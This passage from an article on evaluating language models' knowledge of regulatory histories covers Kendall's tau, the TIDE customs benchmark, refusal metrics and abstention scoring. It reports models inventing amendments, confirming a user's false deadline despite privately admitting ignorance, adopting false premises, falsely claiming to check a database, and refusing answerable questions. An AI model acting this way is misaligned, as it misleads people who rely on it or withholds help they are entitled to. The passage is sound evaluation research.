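About one history in four would therefore contain at least one error. The chance of a fully correct account falls to 63% for the nine steps in the AI Act's passage. To get 95% of six-step histories completely right, a model would need to get each step right 99.1% of the time.

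The 74% estimate assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. A model probably knows some laws well and others hardly at all, so its errors will cluster in the same histories. The share of flawless histories could range from 70%, if no two errors fell in the same history, to 95%, if the errors clustered perfectly. The estimate is close to the bottom of that range, so it is fairly pessimistic for a model with this accuracy.

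A grader also has to decide how much credit to give a partly correct order. A common measure is *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of events and classes a pair as concordant if the answer puts the two events in their true order, or discordant if it reverses them.

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random orders. Six events make 15 pairs. Swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and leaves 14 in the correct order, so tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or about 0.87. Swapping the first and last events instead reverses nine pairs, and tau drops to −0.2.

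A grader has to leave invented events out of the measure, because they have no true position to compare with. In the constructed answer, five events correspond to real ones: the proposal, the Council's approval, Parliament's vote, the Act's entry into force and the amendment. Only one of their ten pairs is in the wrong order, so tau is 0.8, even though five of the six statements are false. The wrong date, the reversed change and the confusion of a bill with a law don't lower tau either, because they don't affect the order.

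A good score for putting events in order is also weak evidence that a model knows a regulation's history when the regulation followed the standard path. Anyone who knows how the EU makes laws could put the nine steps in the right order for a regulation they had never heard of.

### A test on Bangladeshi customs rules

The order of events is harder to guess when a government changes the same rule repeatedly. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called TIDE, released in August 2026. It has 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Most of the documents are short orders on matters such as duty rates. Almost all the documents mix Bangla and English, and 97% give dates in both the Bangla and Gregorian calendars.

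Gemini 3.1 Pro arranged the provisions into timelines and wrote questions from them. Two customs experts reviewed every question and answer, found about 95% correct, and fixed or replaced the rest. Nine models then answered the questions closed-book, with ten retrieved clauses, or with the full source documents.

In the sorting task, a model receives a shuffled list of changes without their dates and must put them in order. Only a perfect order counts. For most questions with written answers, three model judges decide whether the answer matches each date in the reference and whether its meaning is right. A program turns their majority verdicts into a score:

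- If the reference has one date, a wrong date scores 0. The right date with the wrong meaning scores 0.5, and getting both right scores 1.
- If the reference has several dates, the answer earns half a point multiplied by the share of dates that are right. It earns the other half only if all the dates and the meaning are right.
- If the reference has no date, only the meaning counts.

An answer with two of three dates right therefore scores 0.33, however good its explanation is. When a question asks what happened some time after an earlier change, the required precision depends on the length of the gap. The model must give the full date for gaps of up to three months, the month and year for longer gaps measured in months, and only the year for gaps measured in years.

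The judges must also treat an answer that reverses the direction of a change as wrong in meaning. "Raised to 15%" and "lowered to 15%" contain the same number, but an importer who confused them would misunderstand whether the duty had gone up or down.

These grading rules are strict about dates and directions but lenient about additions. Extra dates don't count against an answer unless they conflict with the reference, and the judges never see the source documents, so a model could add an invented amendment to an otherwise correct answer and still get full marks. The sorting task doesn't let a model add events.

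This table shows the average share of questions on which the nine models earned full marks, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Closed-book | Retrieved clauses | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named rule | 36% | 84% | 83% |
| Give the value in force on a date, after several changes | 38% | 57% | 63% |
| Say what changed a stated time after an earlier change | 8% | 29% | 50% |
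| Put changes in order | 22% | 27% | 57% |

With retrieval, the models found a value in a single rule far more often than they correctly reconstructed a rule's history. The sorting questions have 3.5 events on average. If half had three events and half had four, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the closed-book models did only about twice as well as chance. Retrieval hardly helped, probably because the ten retrieved clauses often left out one of the changes.

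Requiring a perfect order makes the results look worse than they are. The models put 67% of pairs of events in the right order with retrieval and 81% with full documents, which correspond to average Kendall's tau values of about 0.34 and 0.62.

### Right dates attached to the wrong changes

Without documents, 35% of the answers to questions with dates had the right date but the wrong meaning, and only 2% had the right meaning but the wrong date. This looks like fabricated history, in which the date is plausible and the content is made up. But part of the pattern comes from the questions, because a model asked what changed six years after June 2016 can get credit for the date just by adding six to 2016.

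Sobhani and colleagues report that, with full documents, 20% of answers still had the right date but the wrong change, while 10% had the right change but the wrong date. These figures don't support their conclusion that full documents reverse the pattern and make a wrong date for a correct change the main remaining error.

In one published example, two models replaced a real cut with invented increases. Bangladesh set the duty-free baggage allowance for airline crew at 300 US dollars in 2016 and cut it to 150 dollars in June 2025. Asked what happened nine years after the 2016 rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that the change had come after eight years, in 2024, and had raised the allowance to 400 dollars. Qwen3.6-35B described an increase to 500 dollars in 2023 and added that there was no official record of a change in 2025. According to another question in the benchmark, the allowance was still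 300 dollars in 2023 and 2024, so neither increase took place.

The sorting task had a similar question, in which the correct order was 100, 300 and then 150 dollars. All nine models put the amounts in ascending order when tested closed-book. Sobhani and colleagues attribute these errors to an assumption that regulatory values only go up. That seems plausible, but the cut to 150 dollars may be missing from some models' training data. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a reported knowledge cutoff of January 2025, five months before the cut. However, GPT-5.2, whose cutoff is August 2025, made the same mistake. Eight of the nine models found the right order when given the documents.

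A model can also invent an event while correcting the user. One question stated that, under rules of 18 May 2025, customs authorities had 10 working days to release a guarantee after goods had passed through the country. The real period is 7 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering closed-book, replied that the date was wrong and that Bangladesh had issued the rules on 18 May 2022. It then confirmed the false 10-day period. In its reasoning, it admitted that it did not know the rules, and saying so would have been a much better answer. The model often declined to answer other questions in the test, which partly explains its low closed-book scores.

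Models can also err when the user's message contains a false history. Closed-book models adopted the false claim 65% of the time, and supplying full documents reduced this to 16%. In one case, the prompt wrongly attributed a change in a tariff code to a 2015 order. GPT-5.2 agreed when it answered from memory, but with retrieval it correctly identified an order of 1 July 2016.

The percentages probably overstate how badly today's best models would do, since none of the nine tested is among them. A low closed-book score may also mean that a model never saw the document in training, which is hard to check because most of the developers don't disclose what their training data cover.

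### Invented official acts outside the laboratory

The Bangladeshi examples are about administrative orders, not bills that passed through a parliament. The 2024 test by Dahl and colleagues covered the histories of American court cases, which go through a different process.

The commentator Ana Navarro-Cardenas wrote on X that President Woodrow Wilson had pardoned a brother-in-law named Hunter deButts. The claim came from ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history*. This case is closer to an invented legislative history, although it too involves no bill. A pardon is a formal act with a date and a named recipient, and a model can make up such details as plausibly as it can those of a vote or a signature.

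Elizabeth Lopatto, who investigated the story for The Verge, found no trace of a brother-in-law of Wilson's named Hunter deButts. She said she couldn't prove that Wilson had never pardoned someone of that name, only that any such person was not his brother-in-law. The false claim that Parliament rejected the AI Act in October 2023 would be easier to disprove, because EUR-Lex lists the formal steps of the procedure and that vote isn't among them.

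## How the failures are detected and told apart

A tester can use EUR-Lex to check whether Parliament held a vote, but not to find out why a chatbot got the history wrong. A false or missing answer about a rule can come from old training data, a bad search, a developer's restriction or a misread document, and the reply often looks the same in each case. The tester can narrow down the cause by asking the question again under different conditions, though some causes remain hidden from anyone outside the company that built the model.

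### What an accuracy score hides

Suppose three chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions about deadlines correctly. On the other 40, the first gives vague replies, the second declines to answer and the third gives false deadlines. All three have an accuracy of 60%, although the third is the most dangerous to rely on.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply judged fair despite containing a false claim.

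The mix of failures can differ widely between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on PopQA, a set of factual questions, a Llama model refused 62.9% of the time and a Qwen model 1.7%. If a grader put wrong answers and refusals under one label, that label would cover mostly refusals for Llama and mostly wrong answers for Qwen.

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This separates false answers from missing ones, but a vague reply that doesn't contradict the reference answer is graded "not attempted", just like a plain "I don't know". The "incorrect" grade also groups together outdated periods, wrong offices and invented court rulings. A grader can't sort the replies by how cautious they sound either, since most wrong answers aren't hedged.

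### Six checks on one question

The operator's question about the chemical spill she found on 2 March 2026 can show how to tell these failures apart. By that date, a 15-day limit had replaced the 30-day one. The steps below combine methods from several studies, none of which tested the full sequence.

1. **Fix the official text and the date.** The tester saves the version that applies to a spill found on 2 March 2026 and writes down the expected answer, 15 days, before reading any reply.
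2. **Check whether the question asked for the fact and the reply gave it.** The tester asks with search turned off. "Report promptly" doesn't give a period. If the question left out the date of the spill, the model should have asked for it.
3. **Ask again and require an answer.** The tester adds that the reply must give a number of days.
4. **Supply the source.** The tester pastes in the amended regulations and asks the original question.
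5. **Turn on search.** The tester removes the pasted text and lets the model find its own.
6. **Ask for the earlier version.** The tester asks, with search off again, how long an operator had to report a spill found in May 2024. The answer is 30 days.

Each check needs a new conversation, or text pasted earlier will influence later replies. It also needs to be repeated several times, because a chatbot may search on one attempt and not on the next.

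| Pattern of replies | What it suggests | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| No answer at first, then "15 days" when the model must answer | Unwarranted caution, or a restriction on the subject | That the model knew the period, since it may have guessed |
| No answer at first, a wrong one when the model must answer, "15 days" with the text | Warranted abstention | That the model declined because it recognised the gap |
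| "30 days" from memory, "15 days" with the text, "30 days" for 2024 | A stale answer | That the training data lacked the amendment |
| "45 days" from memory, "15 days" with the text | An ordinary factual error | That the model never saw the right figure |
| "15 days" for both 2026 and 2024 | Current law applied to past events | That the model can't recall the old rule |
| "15 days" with the text, "30 days" with search | The search found an old page, or the model didn't search | Which of the two happened, unless the tester can see the searches |
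| No answer even with the text | A restriction, or a failure to read the text | Which of the two it was |
| Different votes and rulings each time the tester asks for the history | A fabricated sequence | That events which stay the same are real |

Only the sixth check catches a model that wrongly applies the 15-day limit to a spill from 2024. Such a model can still correctly answer "15 days" for the 2026 spill, and most tests would end there.

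A score below chance on many yes-or-no questions is another sign that a model is relying on outdated law, as in the German test. A single yes-or-no question shows very little because a guess is right half the time, so asking "Is the period now 15 days?" is a poor substitute for the third check. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to refuse more often when a fact was harder to produce, but no model refused to judge a fact that the user stated. A tester who wants to ask for confirmation should pair the true statement with a false one.

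In the same study, Gemini models' answers often included claims to "check" a database before judging a statement, although as far as the researchers knew, the models had no web search. Such a claim therefore can't replace a record of the model's searches.

### Requiring an answer to refused questions

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025; not the pair who studied political censorship in Chinese models) used the third check to measure how well 16 models choose which questions to refuse. In the first pass, the models could return "UNANSWERED". In the second, the researchers repeated only the refused questions, told the models to always answer, and gave them ten sample questions with answers. They counted another refusal as wrong.

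If the model refuses a question and then gets it wrong in the second pass, the refusal was probably warranted. If it gets the question right, it may have withheld something it knew.

The researchers summarise the results in a *Refusal Index*, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong when it must answer. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. They observe only whether the model refused each question and whether its answer was right, not the probabilities themselves, so they estimate the correlation from the counts of these outcomes, using a statistical model based on the normal distribution.

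Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it answered them all. Refusing at random would avoid about 20 of those errors, while refusing only questions it would get wrong would avoid 40.

| Errors among the 40 refused questions | Refusal Index |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 25 | about 0.30 |
| 29 | about 0.52 |
| 40 | 1 |

On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index, 0.52, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 0.12. GPT-4.1 scored 0.28, so in the illustrative case it would catch only about five more errors than it would by refusing at random. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be better at choosing which questions to refuse.

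Telling a model to be careful doesn't seem to make it much better at choosing which questions to refuse. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The refusal rates changed a lot, but the index, which measures how well a model refuses the questions it would get wrong, stayed fairly stable except for Gemma 3 12B.

The index needs many questions to be stable, so the second answer to a single question is only weak evidence. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index may not suit refusals that come from safety rules, and the same presumably applies to restrictions on subjects such as elections. Small differences between models deserve little weight. For Gemma 3 12B, the published estimate of 0.25 lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

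Examining a model's internal activity can't replace these checks. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors of two small open models into those that come from a strong learned association and those that don't. For example, a model may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often appear together. Internally, such an error looks much like correct recall. With a Llama model, existing detectors told these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. For the other errors, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93.

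Stale answers plausibly belong to the first group, since "30 days" would have appeared alongside the name of the regulations for years. If so, the model's internal state will look much the same whether "30 days" is still correct or out of date, and the only way to find out is to check the official text.

### When the supplied text has a defect

The fourth check assumes that the pasted text contains a clear answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when it doesn't. They started with questions that leading models had answered well from the supplied documents, then used language models to introduce defects in 176 ways. The defects fall into six types, illustrated by these constructed examples about the chemical regulations.

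| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The duty falls on "the operator", but two companies operate the site. |
| Contradiction | One paragraph gives 15 days and another gives 30 for the same spill. |
| Missing information | The text gives the new period but not its start date, and the user asks for the date. |
| False premise | The user asks which court imposed the change, but the text shows that Parliament made it. |
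| Wrong level of detail | The user asks for the average reporting time nationwide, but the text covers only two sites. |
| Request for an opinion | The user asks whether the new period is fair. |

Some alterations were mild enough that the model should still have answered. For the rest, it had to refuse and identify the type of defect.

With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models detected a problem, because a refusal that named the wrong defect counted as a failure. The models used missing information as a catch-all reason and cited it in a quarter of all their replies to single documents. If the text contains two conflicting periods and the chatbot replies that it contains none, the operator may look for a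 missing page instead of asking which paragraph applies.

When GPT-4o should have refused, it failed to do so only 4.3% of the time, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. A test made up entirely of defective texts would not measure these unnecessary refusals, so the model would look excellent. Models that missed fewer defects tended to refuse more answerable questions. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

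Every model in the test dates from 2025 or earlier, and the defects are tidier than those in real collections of law. An expert rejected about 7% of a sample of the single-document items and 12% of the others. The rates are therefore a weak guide to current models, but the design is still useful. A tester can run the fourth check twice, first with the complete regulations and then with the start date deleted. A reliable model should give the date the first time and report that it is missing the second time.

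### Does the answer change when the rule changes?

A model can also answer correctly without using the text it was given. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five open models a case and a rule and asked whether the case complied. The cases came from 20 areas, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the policies of online platforms. The researchers then kept the case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not".

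The verdicts differed from the original in only 1.3% to 9.4% of these tests, depending on the model. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule and 88% to 92% without it. The fifth, a safety filter that the researchers had adapted to the task, was right only 51% of the time and called almost everything compliant.

This is probably because most of the case descriptions reveal the answer. If a description mentions that a company hid a spill from the authorities for a year, a reader can guess the verdict without reading the regulations. High accuracy on such cases is poor evidence that a model can apply an unfamiliar rule or detect an amendment to a familiar one.

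Sadhu and colleagues also looked at the cases where deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In these cases, substituting another rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Most of this increase seems to come from how the researchers chose the cases, although they conclude that models follow the rule closely when it matters. They calculate that 67% to 72% of the verdicts would have changed even if the verdicts before and after the substitution had been unrelated, and only one model clearly exceeded its expected rate.

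The models also received only the first 300 characters of each rule, which may sometimes have left out the decisive clause. On a set of contract questions with a closer link between text and answer, one model changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 8% in the main test, so the low figures depend partly on the material.

Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding didn't reliably help. It lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where verdicts had been least sensitive to the rule. So a quoted clause is weak evidence that the answer depends on that clause.

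For a deadline or an amount, a tester can adapt the method by changing the number in the pasted regulations. If they give 12 days instead of 15, a model that reads them should reply "12 days" or point out that the text differs from the version it remembers. If it replies "15 days" without comment, it is probably answering from memory. A reply of "12 days" is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, because the model is unlikely to get that number from memory or from the description of the spill.

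### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

Once a grader has separated right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, a score can weight them differently. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *p* is the probability of being right and *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the earlier formula for the expected score, *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), becomes (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* exceeds *t*.

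At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) The expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence, so the model should answer, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at 60% confidence, so it should abstain.

With this penalty, the chatbot that gave 40 false deadlines averages −0.6 points per question. The other two still average 0.6 each, because vague replies and refusals both score zero. To tell vague replies from refusals, a grader has to count them separately.

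The penalty can also reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA results from Pan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got 34% of the questions right and about 60% wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 9% right and about 6% wrong and refused the rest. GPT-4.1 is much more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. At a penalty of 3, both score below zero, so a program that always abstained would score higher than either. The researchers hadn't told either model about the penalty, and both might have answered differently if they had.

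Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon also tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Testers should therefore try several thresholds before concluding that a model abstains when it should.

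### Users who need an answer

One objection to abstention is that it leaves the user without an answer. An operator dealing with a spill has to act, and a correct guess would help her more than "I don't know". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that a model that refuses every question avoids mistakes but provides no answers.

The threshold can depend on how serious an error would be. If a wrong answer about an office's opening hours means a short walk for someone, 0.5 seems reasonable. For a reporting deadline with a heavy fine, 0.9 is easier to defend.

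The scoring can also include a penalty for not answering. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention loses *c*, answering is better when *p* is greater than (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. For the operator, *c* is small if she can open the regulations in a few minutes, and larger if she can't find them or can't read the language.

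Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty matched to real harm is impractical for a general benchmark, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary threshold openly. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a company that offers a chatbot for tax deadlines knows much more about its users and can set a threshold to suit them.

A separate component that decides whether to show each answer may also let a model answer more questions with fewer errors. Terven and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-14B. On one dataset, the system answered 30.9% of questions, with an error rate of 14.5% among those answers, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler filter that used the model's own confidence. On a second dataset, the system still scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. A developer would need to test such a component on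 questions about regulation before relying on it there.

### What human review must still decide

Someone with legal knowledge has to decide which text governs the question, particularly when official pages give different dates, and whether an answer of "it depends" reflects a real condition in the law. Altering the rule shows whether a verdict changes, but not whether the new verdict is legally correct, and Sadhu and colleagues didn't check that. If a model grades the answers, people have to compare a sample of its marks with their own, as in the German study, and check that the expected answers are right.

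A reviewer can check what information the system had, including any documents it retrieved, to judge whether the model was right to abstain. Finding out why it abstained is harder. If the model declines to answer even with the regulations pasted in, only the developer may be able to tell whether an instruction caused the refusal.

People also have to choose *t*, because it sets how many unnecessary checks of the official text are acceptable to avoid one missed deadline. The operator, her employer and the company that runs the chatbot may well disagree about that number.
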